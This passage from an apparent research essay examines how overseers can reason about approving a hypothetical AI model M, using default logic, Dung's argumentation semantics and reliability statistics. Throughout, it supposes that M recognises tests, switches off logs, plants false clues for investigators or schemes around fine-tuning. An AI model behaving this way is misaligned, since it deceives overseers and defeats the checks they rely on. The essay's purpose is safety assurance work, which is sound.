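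The developer could store the log on a separate machine that M cannot control. The claim "M cannot switch off the log" would then depend on permissions and network connections, which people can list and check. The developer could argue for the claim deductively without knowing anything about M's behaviour, so it would not matter whether M could tell it was being tested.

Guards work best when someone can specify what they should block. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that this is difficult for general-purpose agents, which may do almost any task a person does at a computer. Correct results for such tasks are hard to define or check. The guard may itself need AI, and Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that it be different from the model it monitors and demonstrably more reliable. But to demonstrate that, the developer would need a safety argument about another neural network. Self-driving cars raise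 a similar difficulty. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby maintain that nobody can assure that a machine-learned perception system builds an accurate picture of the world.

They also advise policymakers to focus on near-term harms from fairly capable systems, partly because they thought artificial general intelligence was far off when they wrote in 2025. That judgement looks much weaker after another year of rapid progress, but the argument for guards does not depend on it. The more capable a model is, the more reason its developer has not to rely on its good behaviour, though the model may also be better at getting around the guards.

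An overseer who followed Bloomfield and Rushby could approve M for tasks where the guards would contain any failure, such as drafting code that a separate program verifies before anyone runs it. For open-ended work with access to important systems, the overseer would have to either refuse approval or explicitly assume that the presumption about M's behaviour holds.

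## The case for probabilities

An overseer who has to assume that M will behave well needs to know how likely that assumption is to be wrong, and they can't learn this from the label "accepted". The same argument could be accepted whether M fails seriously once in a million tasks, which may be tolerable, or once in a hundred, which may be intolerable. Defenders of probabilities want the overseer to estimate the chance of each harm, weigh it by how bad the harm would be, and compare the result with the benefits of release. The overseer could then meet the demand that somebody state the remaining risk, which default logic, lists of defeaters and Dung's labels don't fully meet.

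Words like "low risk" are a poor substitute for a figure. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, recall that officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion interpreted "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the invasion's failure. But they also recall the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk, while engineers were seriously worried about how the shuttle's seals would perform in the cold.

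### What 1,000 clean tests allow

Argument A is easy to quantify. Suppose M fails each task with the same unknown probability p, that the tasks are independent, and that the tests are a random sample of the tasks M will be used for. The chance of 1,000 successes in a row is then (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. Statisticians call 0.3% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, because if the true rate were higher, M would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 tests.

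At a failure rate of 0.3%, M would fail about 300 times in 100,000 uses. Those failures might be as minor as clumsy emails or as serious as deleted databases. To lower the bound to one failure in 100,000 uses, the developer would need about 300,000 tests without a failure.

Argument B is an objection to the assumption that the tests are representative of use. The calculation has two inputs, the number of tests and the number of failures, and B changes neither. If M recognised all 1,000 tests, the bound is still 0.3%, but it applies only to tasks that M recognises as tests.

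The assumption of independence is easier to relax. If the 1,000 tasks were variations on 20 templates, they might provide little more evidence than 20 tests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) derives cautious bounds that allow for an assessor's doubts about independence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines how far assuming independence can make a supposedly cautious claim too optimistic. Their bounds are for operational testing, which is meant to mimic real use, so B still needs a separate answer.

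An overseer can put a number on B too. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for the overall risk when the argument behind an estimate may be wrong:

overall risk = P × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong)

where P is the chance that the argument is right. Suppose the overseer gives the tests an 80% chance of being representative. If they are, the overseer's best estimate of the failure rate is 0.1%, and if they aren't, it is 5%. The overall rate is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 5%, or 1.08%. With 100,000 clean tests of the same kind, the 0.1% might fall to 0.001%, but the overall rate would still be 1.00%. If the disguised tests in argument E raised the chance of representativeness to 98%, the overall rate would fall to about 0.2%. The figures are invented, but the comparison would help an overseer decide which evidence to ask for next.

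### Weighing the five arguments

Evidence supports a claim to the extent that it would be surprising if the claim were false. Confirmation measures express this as a number. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, describe several, including one that I. J. Good developed with Alan Turing while breaking codes in the Second World War, and one that Kemeny and Oppenheim published in 1952. For a claim H and evidence X, they are:

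Good: log [ P(X | H) / P(X | not-H) ]

Kemeny and Oppenheim: [ P(X | H) − P(X | not-H) ] / [ P(X | H) + P(X | not-H) ]

P(X | H) is the probability of seeing X if H is true. Both measures are zero for irrelevant evidence and negative for evidence against H.

Let H be "M will behave well in use" and X the clean test record. Suppose a well-behaved model has a 99% chance of a clean record and a badly behaved one has a 5% chance. Good's measure is then 1.30 (using base-10 logarithms) and Kemeny and Oppenheim's is 0.90. Adding B changes this, because a badly behaved model that recognises tests might have a 90% chance of a clean record. The measures then fall to 0.04 and 0.05. The record is now almost worthless as evidence for H, because the overseer would expect to see it whether or not H is true. Pollock's undercutting defeat thus has a counterpart in probability.

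The ratio inside Good's measure also shows how far the overseer should change their mind. By Bayes' theorem, the odds on H after seeing the evidence are the earlier odds multiplied by that ratio. Suppose the overseer starts at even odds and thinks a stopped log is ten times as likely if M will behave badly. This gives a factor of 0.1, which D raises to 0.8. E lowers a badly behaved model's chance of a clean record from 90% to 20%. If the tests and the log are independent given H, the chance that M will behave well changes as follows.

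| Arguments on record | Factor from tests | Factor from log | Chance that M will behave well |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19.8 | none | 95% |
| A, B | 1.1 | none | 52% |
| A, B, C | 1.1 | 0.1 | 10% |
| A, B, C, D | 1.1 | 0.8 | 47% |
| A, B, C, D, E | 4.95 | 0.8 | 80% |

Dung's labelling marks A "in" in both the first and last rows, but the probability falls from 95% to 80% between them because the approval now depends on D and E. A second overseer might think that a badly behaved model still had a 50% chance of a clean record after E, which would make the last figure 61%. The two overseers could use the method to see exactly where they disagreed, but not to settle who was right.

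Assessors can also be highly confident in a claim when the evidence for it is weak. In an invented example by Bloomfield and Rushby, a program that passes its tests is 99.49% likely to be correct. Yet an incorrect program would pass the same tests 33% of the time, so Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure is only 0.50. The probability is high mainly because the assessors were already about 98.5% confident before any testing. A developer who already trusts M could report a similar figure, so an overseer should ask how much of it came from the evidence.

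### Surviving a long run

Aviation faces the problem of the 100,000 uses on a larger scale. Regulators expect no catastrophic failure in the whole working life of an aircraft type, which may be 100 million flights or more, and nobody can fly that many tests. Rushby explains how certification can work anyway, using a model from Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*. The probability of surviving n uses without failure is

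f + (1 − f)(1 − q)ⁿ

where f is the probability that the software has no faults at all, and q is the probability that it fails on any one use if it does have faults. As n grows, the second part shrinks towards zero, but f stays the same. If f is 0.9 and q is 0.001, the chance of surviving 1,000 uses is 93.7%, and the chance of surviving any larger number never drops below 90%. Evidence that the software was built correctly therefore sets a floor that no realistic amount of testing could provide.

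The 10% chance of faults still matters, and nobody knows q. Strigini and Povyakalo showed that assessors can assume its worst possible value. If f is above 0.9, the resulting prediction stays well above the floor as long as the software has completed more than a tenth of the total run without failure. Test flights amount to far less than a tenth of an aircraft type's working life. But they can support a prediction for a small fleet's first few months, and that fleet's record then supports predictions for a larger one.

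Industries have made opposite assumptions about f. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, early nuclear regulators in effect set it to zero and relied on extensive testing, typically to show that q was below 1 in 1,000. If they had accepted an f of 0.9, showing that q was below 1 in 100 would have given the same probability of failure at much lower cost.

Rushby thinks the model applies even to autonomous systems, with suitable adjustments. For a neural network, though, it is hard to see how anyone would estimate f, since nobody can check the network part by part. If f is zero, the chance of n clean uses is just (1 − q)ⁿ. An overseer who considers every value of q equally likely before testing would put that chance at (r + 1)/(r + n + 1) after r clean tests. After 1,000 clean tests, M has an even chance of completing another 1,000 tasks without failure and about a 1% chance of completing 100,000.

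A developer could make the weaker claim that M is "quasi fault-free", meaning that any faults it has almost never cause failures. This would restore most of the floor, but the developer would again need evidence other than tests. A simple guard around M is a better candidate. If engineers can justify an f of 0.9 for the program that stops M from switching off the log, the floor applies to that failure, however M behaves.

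### Small doubts add up

A safety case usually depends on many uncertain claims. Under the sum-of-doubts rule, the doubt about a conclusion that follows from several claims is at most the sum of the doubts about those claims, where doubt is 1 minus probability. Suppose the case for M needs the tests to be representative (90% likely), the grading to be right (97%) and the records to be complete (98%). The doubts add up to 15%, so confidence in the conclusion is at least 85%. This limit holds whether or not the claims are independent. If they are, multiplying their probabilities gives 86%.

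Systems that accept conclusions outright don't track how doubt accumulates. Suppose a case contains 1,000 independent presumptions, each 99.9% likely to be true. If no objections are on record, default logic puts them all in one extension, along with the statement that all 1,000 are true. But the probability of that statement is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the overseer would be accepting something that is probably false.

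The philosopher Henry Kyburg made the difficulty famous with his lottery paradox. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, it seems reasonable to believe that any given ticket will lose. Together these beliefs imply that every ticket will lose, which we know is false. Pollock replies that we should believe only that each ticket will very probably lose, not that it will lose. The arguments about the individual tickets are equally good and can't all be right, so they defeat one another, which he calls collective defeat. He supports this by pointing out that it is rational to buy a ticket if it costs a dollar and the prize is a billion dollars, yet someone who was justified in believing that the ticket would lose should refuse to buy it, however large the prize.

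Kyburg disagrees, as do Etherington, Kraus and Perlis. They think it is reasonable to conclude that any single ticket will lose. Kyburg avoids the contradiction by denying that someone who accepts each of several claims must also accept them all together. A defender of his view could answer the bet by saying that the decision to buy should depend on the odds, whatever the buyer believes about the ticket. That seems right for safety decisions, since an overseer may believe that M will behave well tomorrow and still insist on a shutdown procedure.

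Pollock's answer is also harder to apply to a safety case than to a lottery. In a lottery, everyone knows that some ticket will win, so the arguments against the individual tickets defeat one another. In the safety case, there is only a 63% chance that at least one of the 1,000 presumptions is false, so it is less clear that the presumptions defeat one another. Kyburg's restriction is more useful here because it forbids the overseer to combine the presumptions without checking how likely they are to be true together.

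### Twelve methods under test

The arithmetic above is sound, but it needs starting probabilities and a correct account of how the claims depend on each other. Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate confidence in a whole safety case. Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 of them for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Five used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related systems, which let an assessor leave some belief uncommitted. The remaining one took weighted averages.

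Where they could, Graydon and Holloway reproduced a method's published example and then varied it to see whether the results stayed plausible. They found counterexamples to nine methods. Two of the others had no worked example that they could reproduce, and the example for the third was unsuitable, so those three escaped without passing. (Rushby's later summary, that all 12 can give implausible results, goes too far.)

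One counterexample concerned a system whose safety depended on a complete list of hazards. The method gave 89.996% confidence that the system was safe when confidence in the list was 99.9%, and still gave 86.404% when confidence in the list fell to 0.01%. In other methods, strong evidence about many hazards can hide missing evidence about one. An overseer using such a method could approve M because of 19 good findings, even though there was no finding on the twentieth question, whether M recognises tests.

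There was little direct evidence that the methods worked. One method's developers had 31 master's students assess arguments. The method's results differed from the students' judgements by about as much as the students' own judgements differed between two attempts, but the method's settings came from the same experiment. For another method, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed in a survey that it would make assessments more accurate, which shows that it appealed to them but is little evidence that it works. Graydon and Holloway concluded that such methods need more validation before anyone recommends them as a basis for releasing critical systems.

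Bloomfield and Rushby reply that people should calculate confidence only after judging the argument sound. Nobody would judge the argument sound with 0.01% confidence in the hazard list, so the assessment would stop there. They also multiply by confidence in the list, which would reduce the result to 0.009%. This deals with the extreme cases but is little help with M, because an honest developer would leave the claim "M will behave well in use" unsupported, and the calculation would never start.

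### Numbers on a frontier AI case

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* tests the arithmetic on part of a published template for arguing that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The claim was that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. It depended on detecting the attack within a day, revising the safety case within five days, and removing the model within one more day. The team chose illustrative probabilities for seven components, such as 60% for the evidence about detection. Summing the doubts gave a confidence of 0, and multiplying the probabilities gave about 20%.

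The team then calculated that 95% confidence in this one fragment would require about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components. A full safety case has many more components, and some of them are predictions about people, such as whether executives would withdraw a profitable model. The team doubted that anyone could justify such high figures.

It also tried to make the starting estimates less subjective. Fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, played experts in 40 professions and revised their estimates over up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of a human forecasting community. The panel then assessed eight possible defeaters of the cyber case. It gave seven of them a 62% to 73% chance of being right, and gave 19% to the eighth, that a model schemes and so gets around fine-tuning. Repeated runs produced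 similar figures, but copies of one model can agree because they share the same mistake. Success on forecasting questions is also weak evidence that the panel can judge whether a model is scheming.

The totals were low partly because, in both calculations, every extra claim that carries any doubt lowers the result. A more thorough case can therefore score worse than a careless one. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use, though they think multiplication is right for the seven-day claim because each stage depends on the one before. When two kinds of evidence independently support the same claim, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the doubts instead. If testing gives 95% confidence and a separate analysis gives 90%, the combined doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%.

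They then multiply the resulting 99.5% by their confidence that the two kinds of evidence really are independent and sufficient. If that is 90%, the total is about 89.5%. This is lower than the 95% from testing alone, which can't be right if the only worry is that the two kinds of evidence overlap. Overlap might make the analysis redundant, but the tests would still support 95% confidence.

The AI team still found the estimates worth producing, because doing so exposed weaknesses in the case. The team also discussed stating the probability in the claim itself. "The chance that misuse causes more than a stated loss is below 1%" is easier to support than "the model poses no cyber risk", and it gives the person deciding whether to accept the risk a specific figure to consider.

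### Arguments with probabilities and weights

Some researchers add numbers to Dung's diagram. In one form of probabilistic argumentation, each argument has a probability of holding up, and the overseer adds the probabilities of all the combinations in which A is accepted. Suppose that A, B and C certainly hold up, D does so with probability 0.9 and E with probability 0.8. A is accepted only if both D and E hold up, so if they are independent, the probability that A is accepted is 72%. The probability that M will behave well could be higher or lower, since A's conclusion could be false even if A is accepted, or true even if A is defeated.

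Weighted argumentation assigns strengths to arguments or attacks. Rushby describes Carneades, a system in which people attach weights to the evidence for and against a claim and compare the totals. He would not accept a finished safety case on that basis. Other versions let the overseer disregard attacks whose combined weight falls within a budget. This is reasonable for 20 tasks that only one person graded. But if the budget were large enough to cover B, the overseer could approve M even though nobody had shown that the tests measured anything relevant.

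## Does the verdict stay cautious when evidence conflicts?

An overseer who sets a budget for ignoring attacks takes a risk deliberately, but an overseer can also approve M by accident because of how the chosen system handles contradictory findings. Logicians test their systems on small puzzles containing such contradictions, and every system gives a doubtful answer to some of them. Answers that would lead an overseer to approve M wrongly are more worrying than those that would lead to a wrong refusal.

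### Two defaults that contradict each other

Suppose the overseer has one normal default for each side of the dispute about the stopped log:

Passed : Good / Good

LogStopped : not Good / not Good

M passed its tests, and the log stopped. Applying either rule blocks the other, so the theory has two extensions, one containing Good and the other "not Good". Horty (2002), in *Skepticism and floating conclusions*, compares three policies for drawing a conclusion from such a theory:

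- choose one extension and accept everything in it;
- accept any statement that appears in at least one extension;
- accept only the statements that appear in every extension.

It is cautious (logicians say "skeptical") to accept only the conclusions that all the extensions share, and permissive ("credulous") to choose one extension or accept anything that appears in at least one.

Horty thinks people often, and sensibly, choose one extension in daily life. But this policy cannot define what follows from a theory, because two people may choose differently. M's developer would choose the extension with Good, a critic would choose the other, and neither would have made a logical mistake. Another policy is to accept anything that appears in some extension, but this gives both Good and "not Good". An overseer could soften this to "there is good reason to believe that M will behave well, and good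 reason to believe that it won't". That is consistent and useful as a list of things to investigate, but it leaves open what to conclude about M.

Pollock thinks permissive acceptance is wrong as a policy for belief. If two equally reliable friends disagree about whether it is raining, it is irrational to choose one to believe. Defenders of the policy reply that acting is often better than doing nothing. For example, someone with two equally good picnic sites should just pick one. But a doctor whose evidence is tied between two diseases should not pick one at random, because treating the wrong disease might be much worse than waiting. Pollock answers that we should record the tie and decide separately what to do about it. Releasing M is usually more like the medical case, since the overseer can wait and a wrong release may be irreversible.

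However, cautious acceptance does not guarantee a cautious decision. Here it yields neither Good nor "not Good", so an overseer who approves M only if Good follows will refuse, but an operator who suspends M only if "not Good" follows will leave it running. The operator should therefore use the permissive policy for warnings, acting on any warning that appears in at least one extension, while the overseer should use the cautious policy for reassurances.

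### When B and E attack each other

Suppose reviewers find signs that M also recognised the disguised tests that argument E is based on. B and E then attack each other. D still defeats C, and the verdict on M depends on which arguments the overseer accepts.

| Policy | Arguments accepted | Decision on M |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded extension | D | Refuse |
| Any one preferred extension | A, D and E, or B and D | Approve, if the developer may choose |
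| Every preferred extension | D | Refuse |

Pollock's 1994 account gives the same result as the last row. He calls arguments like B and E provisionally defeated, meaning that nobody should accept them but they can still prevent other arguments from being accepted. Under Assurance 2.0, B would also leave the claim about M unsupported until someone refuted B.

Throwing out both B and E because their conflict is unresolved would leave no counterargument to A. Horty designed a system that works much like this, building arguments step by step and dropping any that meets an equally strong counterargument. In *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning*, Prakken shows how this can go wrong. Dixon is a Quaker, so he is probably a pacifist, but he is also a Republican, so he probably isn't. Pacifists tend not to own guns, but Dixon lives in Chicago, where people tend to own them. Even if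 the rule about pacifists is stronger than the rule about Chicagoans, Horty's system concludes that Dixon owns a gun, because it drops the argument that he is a pacifist before that argument can be extended to conclude that he doesn't.

Logicians call an argument in this state a zombie, because it is neither alive nor fully dead. If one study found that M recognises tests and an equally good study found that it does not, Horty's system would drop both findings. Nobody could then infer that the tests were unrepresentative, so the system would accept A. A serious doubt that experts disagreed about would have no more effect than one nobody had raised. The grounded and preferred extensions both avoid this error.

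### Three monitors in a circle

Suppose three programs monitor M. The first reports that the second is unreliable, the second reports the same of the third, and the third reports the same of the first. If the overseer trusts the first, it must reject the second, including the second's report about the third. That leaves no reason to reject the third, whose report undermines the first. The same conflict arises if the overseer starts by trusting either of the others, so there is no stable extension. The grounded extension and the only preferred extension are both empty. Written as defaults, the three reports leave the whole safety case without an extension, including parts that have nothing to do with the monitors.

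In a circle of four monitors, by contrast, the overseer can consistently trust either the first and third or the second and fourth, which gives two preferred extensions, both stable. Pollock thought odd and even circles should be treated the same way. In 1994 he allowed some arguments to have no status when no consistent assignment exists, so that he could reject every member of an odd circle, as he did with an even one.

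Prakken and Horty explain that the difference returns when one member of the circle also reports on something else. In a version about M, the first monitor reports that M sent data to an outside server, while the firewall's records indicate that M sent nothing. If the first and second monitors report each other as unreliable, some preferred extensions include the first monitor's report and others include the firewall's records, so a cautious overseer accepts neither and refuses approval. If a third monitor joins to make an odd circle, no preferred extension can defend the first monitor, even though the third reports nothing about the data. Only the firewall's records survive, so the overseer concludes that M sent nothing and gives approval.

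Pollock came to regard this as a fault and revised his account in 2009. Trevor Bench-Capon, another argumentation researcher, thinks no revision was needed, because an odd circle is a paradox and an even one is a dilemma. A rough calculation gives him some support. Suppose each monitor is 90% likely to be reliable before any reports come in, a reliable one always reports correctly, and an unreliable one accuses its neighbour half the time. After the accusations, the chance that a given monitor is reliable is 49% in a circle of two, 33% in a circle of three and 47% in a circle of four. Odd circles do discredit their members more, but a one-in-three chance that M sent data is no reason to conclude that it didn't. The grounded extension leaves both reports undecided however many monitors are in the circle.

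### Objections that defeat themselves

A critic might object to A by claiming that no argument about a neural network is reliable. The objection is itself an argument about a neural network, so it attacks itself as well as A. The overseer cannot accept it, but neither the grounded nor any preferred extension can include A until some other argument attacks the objection. The framework has no stable extension, and the matching default theory has no extension either. A careless objection that nobody answers could therefore block a sound safety case permanently.

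In 1987 Pollock proposed excluding self-defeating arguments from the start, which would rescue A. But this causes trouble in other cases. Suppose M writes in one transcript that its reports about its own conduct are unreliable, and in another that it did not touch the log. The first statement undermines itself, because it is also a report about M's conduct. If the overseer excludes the argument based on it, M's denial stands unopposed. Prakken and Horty make the same point with a witness who says he is not credible and also testifies against a suspect. It would be strange to rely on his testimony merely because his admission is paradoxical.

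Pollock's 1994 account handles the witness better, because his admission can prevent anyone from relying on his other statements even if nobody believes the admission. The account would also stop the overseer from relying on M's denial. Unfortunately, it lets the critic's objection block A again, because the two cases have the same diagram, in which one argument attacks both itself and one other argument. No method based only on the diagram's arrows can dismiss the critic's objection while still letting M's admission block its denial.

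Baroni and colleagues describe two alternatives, stage and CF2 semantics, that do not require an accepted set to defend itself against every attacker. In these two cases, both semantics give the less cautious answer, accepting A but also M's denial. An overseer would do better to leave A and the denial blocked and ask for a reply. The developer could answer the critic with arguments about neural networks that led to correct predictions. Answering M's admission would require evidence that M's reports about itself match independent records.

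### Two innocent explanations

Two engineers investigate the stopped log. One concludes that a software fault stopped it and that no operator was connected. The other concludes that an operator stopped it for maintenance and that the software had no fault. They can't both be right, but on either account M did nothing and the incident was harmless. Logicians call "harmless" a floating conclusion, because every extension supports it but no single argument for it appears in all of them.

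Cautious default logic accepts "harmless" because both extensions contain it. In argumentation, the overseer also reaches "harmless" by looking for conclusions that every preferred extension supports, but not by looking for arguments that every preferred extension contains. The grounded extension contains neither engineer's argument, so it does not support "harmless".

Horty argues against accepting floating conclusions with the story of a man deciding whether to pay a large deposit on a yacht. He will lose the deposit unless he inherits half a million dollars from one of his parents, who are both dying. His brother and sister, both extremely reliable, each write to him about the inheritance. His brother says that their father's money will go to the brother and their mother's to the man. His sister says that their mother's money will go to her and their father's to the man. Both letters imply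 that he will inherit half a million dollars, yet most people Horty has told the story to would not advise paying the deposit. At least one sibling must be wrong, and both might be, so the man might inherit nothing. Cautious reasoners who accept floating conclusions assume that one of the extensions must be correct, and Horty sees no reason to assume this.

He adds that the problem is worse for default logic than for argumentation. An extension in Reiter's sense contains statements without the reasoning behind them, so the extensions alone don't show which conclusions float. Identifying those conclusions would require changing the logic so that its extensions contain proofs.

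Prakken replies that some floating conclusions are acceptable. Brygt Rykkje has a Norwegian name but was born in Holland. Whether he is Norwegian or Dutch, he probably likes ice skating, and the conflict over his nationality casts no doubt on what people know about either country. But if one witness says that the suspect stabbed the victim and another says that he shot him, the disagreement is a reason to distrust both. Prakken would represent this as an undercutting defeater: when two witnesses contradict each other, neither one's word is good evidence. Both arguments then fail, so nothing supports the floating conclusion. He thinks Horty has found information missing from the examples but has not shown that the pattern of reasoning is invalid.

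Schuster, Broersen and Prakken (2023), in *On Floating Conclusions*, propose accepting floating conclusions by default, with two exceptions. The first is when the conflict discredits the sources, as with the witnesses. The second is when a compromise between the conflicting accounts is plausible and would not support the conclusion. For example, one record might show that M ran unmonitored for ten seconds, too short to do harm, while another shows that it did so for a whole day, which would have triggered an audit. Both imply that nothing bad happened, but M might have run unmonitored for an hour, which could be long enough to do harm and too short to trigger an audit.

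The two engineers show why the source of the conflict matters. Suppose a fault, an operator and M are equally likely causes, and each engineer independently names the right cause 95% of the time and each wrong cause 2.5% of the time. After one engineer blames a fault, the chance that M was responsible is 2.5%. After the other blames an operator, it falls to 1.3%, because two independent mistakes are less likely than one. In this case the conflict makes the verdict "harmless" more secure, contrary to Horty's intuition. But suppose that M, if responsible, would have planted false clues that gave each engineer an even chance of blaming a fault or an operator. The chance that M was responsible is then 34% after one report and 84% after both.

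For a claim of safety, it would therefore be wiser to reverse the default that Schuster and colleagues propose and accept a floating conclusion only after ruling out a common source of error. The case for acting on floating warnings is stronger. If two investigators disagree about how M copied a password but agree that it did, the operator should change the password without waiting for them to settle how. Horty considers a similar objection to his own example, that people might reasonably act on a floating conclusion if the deposit were one dollar. He replies that accepting this would change the purpose of such a logic, since it would have to grade conclusions by how firmly they are supported.

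### What a refuted objection leaves behind

Once replies D and E defeat the objections to argument A, Dung's labelling accepts A as if nobody had objected. Whether A should be as strong as before depends on what the replies establish. If D proves that a fault stopped the log, the incident is no longer evidence against M, but if D shows only that such faults are common, it is still some evidence.

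Horty (2001), in *Argument construction and reinstatement in logics for defeasible reasoning*, criticised two systems for legal argument, one of them by Prakken and Giovanni Sartor. According to Prakken, Horty's complaint was that refuting an objection can bring back a conclusion that nobody should draw. Suppose Microsoft employees tend to be millionaires, new employees tend to have less than half a million dollars, and new employees in department X tend to have at least half a million. If more specific rules take precedence, the rule about department X defeats the rule about new employees. Nothing then opposes the general rule, which leads to the conclusion that a new employee in department X is a millionaire.

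The same pattern could greatly overstate M's safety. Suppose the following rules are all true:

- Assistants typically misbehave in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks.
- Assistants with internet access typically misbehave in more than 1 in 100.
- Assistants with internet access and an output filter typically misbehave in fewer than 1 in 100.

M has internet access and a filter. The rule about filters defeats the rule about internet access, so the general rule applies again. The overseer concludes that M misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, although the evidence about filtered assistants only supports fewer than 1 in 100.

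Prakken agrees that this conclusion is wrong, but he blames the way the rules are written. In his view, they should also state that internet access makes M an exception to the rule about assistants in general. M is then an exception with or without a filter, so the general rule stays blocked. Pollock's subproperty defeater gives this result without an extra rule, because the rate for assistants with internet access differs from the rate for all assistants.

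Prakken wants to keep reinstatement because it is sometimes right. For example, John says that the suspect stabbed the victim, and Bob, a more credible witness, says that the suspect didn't kill him. If Al, who is always right, says that the suspect did kill him, Bob's objection fails and it is reasonable to believe John again. Horty also does not object to reinstatement when the reply attacks an intermediate step, as D does when it attacks the step from "the log stopped" to "M stopped it", so his criticism does not apply to the running example. But when a narrower reassurance restores a general one, a reviewer should check whether the exception still applies, because wrongly restoring the general reassurance leads to approval.

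### Contamination

Suppose one team finds that M stopped the log, another finds that M did not, and a network engineer finds that M cannot reach the payment server. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so someone could combine the first two findings into an argument that M can reach the payment server, which would attack the engineer's finding. In *Contamination in Formal Argumentation Systems*, Caminada gives an example in which a disagreement over whether there is sugar in the coffee prevents anyone from accepting a weather forecast.

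With the grounded extension, the two findings about the log are undecided, so the combined argument is undecided, and so is the engineer's finding. Preferred and stable extensions do better. Each contains one of the two findings about the log, and that finding defeats the combined argument, so the engineer's finding is in all of them. Pollock's later system gives the same result.

Caminada shows that this protection fails if the two conflicting sources each also say that they are unreliable. These self-defeating admissions prevent either side from winning, so the combined argument is never defeated. The only preferred extension is then empty, and there is no stable extension. Caminada points out that malicious people could feed these four statements to a robot that reasons in Pollock's way and make it lose every defeasible conclusion it had drawn.

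In a release decision, the harm would be that M is refused release. The risk would be greater in a system that monitored M during use, because the same four statements could also block the conclusion that M was copying files.

Caminada repairs this by discarding every argument whose steps contradict each other before working out which arguments to accept. This removes the combined argument, which contains both findings about the log. He proves that the accepted conclusions are still consistent and include everything that strictly follows from them. Discarding all self-defeating arguments instead would not preserve the second property, because an overseer could accept that a witness is unreliable without accepting what strictly follows from that.

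Prakken describes another repair, which he developed with Grooters. It applies strict rules only to consistent sets of statements and does not allow one strict step to directly follow another. The second restriction is needed because two strict steps can together derive a conclusion from a contradiction, even when the premises of each step are consistent. For example, someone infers "M stopped the log or M can reach the payment server" from "M stopped the log". They then combine this with "M did not stop the log" and infer that M can reach the payment server. With this restriction, the software might miss some strict consequences that take two steps, so reviewers may have to look for those themselves.

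Doubt can also spread when no particular findings contradict each other. Suppose a safety case contains 500 independent claims, each 99% likely to be true. The chance that at least one is false is 99.3%. A critic might infer that nobody should believe any of them. This is a version of the paradox of the preface, in which an author stands by every claim in a book but admits that it must contain a mistake. Pollock points out that the critic's reasoning would discredit almost everything people believe, including that Alaska exists, if they have only read about it.

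In his solution, the critic must assume that the other 499 claims are true to conclude that claim 37 is the false one. On that assumption, the chance that the case contains a mistake is only 1%, so the 99.3% figure no longer applies. The overseer can keep believing each claim, but should still not believe that all 500 are true.

### Computational cost

Some of these policies are much harder to compute than others. The table gives the worst-case complexity of answering the main questions for a finite diagram of arguments and for a propositional default theory.

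| Question | Cost in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Is A in the grounded extension? | Polynomial |
| Is A in some preferred extension? | NP-complete |
| Is A in every preferred extension? | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does the diagram have a stable extension? | NP-complete |
| Is A in every stable extension? | coNP-complete |
| Does the default theory have an extension? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is Good in some extension of the default theory? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
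| Is Good in every extension of the default theory? | Π₂ᵖ-complete |

"Polynomial" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of arguments. For an NP-complete question, software can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes, but nobody knows a polynomial method for finding one in every case. For a coNP-complete question, the same is true of proofs that the answer is no. The classes Σ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ are a level higher, because even checking a proposed proof may require solving an NP-complete problem. Default logic is at this level partly because the software must test whether sets of statements are consistent. Normal defaults guarantee that an extension exists, but deciding whether Good is in some or all of the extensions is as hard as it is with defaults in general.

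Most diagrams are much easier to evaluate than the worst case, especially if few arguments attack each other in circles. Twenty separate pairs of arguments that attack each other already produce more than a million preferred extensions, though good software doesn't have to list them all. The grounded extension is quick to compute only once somebody has the diagram. The number of arguments in it may grow exponentially with the number of rules used to build them, and Caminada's repair requires a consistency check on each argument.

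The verdict can also depend on when the software runs out of time. Prakken and Horty report that Pollock, whose full system is intractable, accepted verdicts based on the reasoning completed so far. More computing can then reverse a verdict without any new evidence, so M might get approval because the program stopped before it built a decisive objection. The procedure for the grounded extension is safer because, on a complete diagram, it never withdraws a label it has assigned. Stopping it early can leave a sound claim undecided but cannot approve an unsound one.

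### The failures against the first two demands

On these examples, the grounded extension is the best basis for approval because it takes little computation and usually leaves a disputed claim undecided. However, it does not prevent wrongful reinstatement and is the most vulnerable to contamination.

| Failure | Does doubt block approval? | Do contradictions stay local? |
|---|---|---|
| Two contradictory defaults, or B and E attacking each other | Yes, unless one favourable extension is enough | Yes |
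| Dropping both sides of a tied dispute | No | Yes |
| Odd circle of monitors | Grounded: yes. Preferred: not always | Default logic: no. Grounded and preferred: yes |
| Self-defeating objection | Yes, but it may block a sound claim for good | Default logic: no. Grounded and preferred: yes |
| Floating conclusion | Grounded: yes. Default logic: no. Preferred: only if the overseer compares arguments | Yes |
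| Reinstated general rule | No, unless the author writes in the exception or uses Pollock's subproperty defeater | Yes |
| Contamination | Yes | Grounded: no. Preferred: not if the sources also discredit themselves. Both: yes, after repair |

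## Can missing counter-evidence count when the model may hide it?

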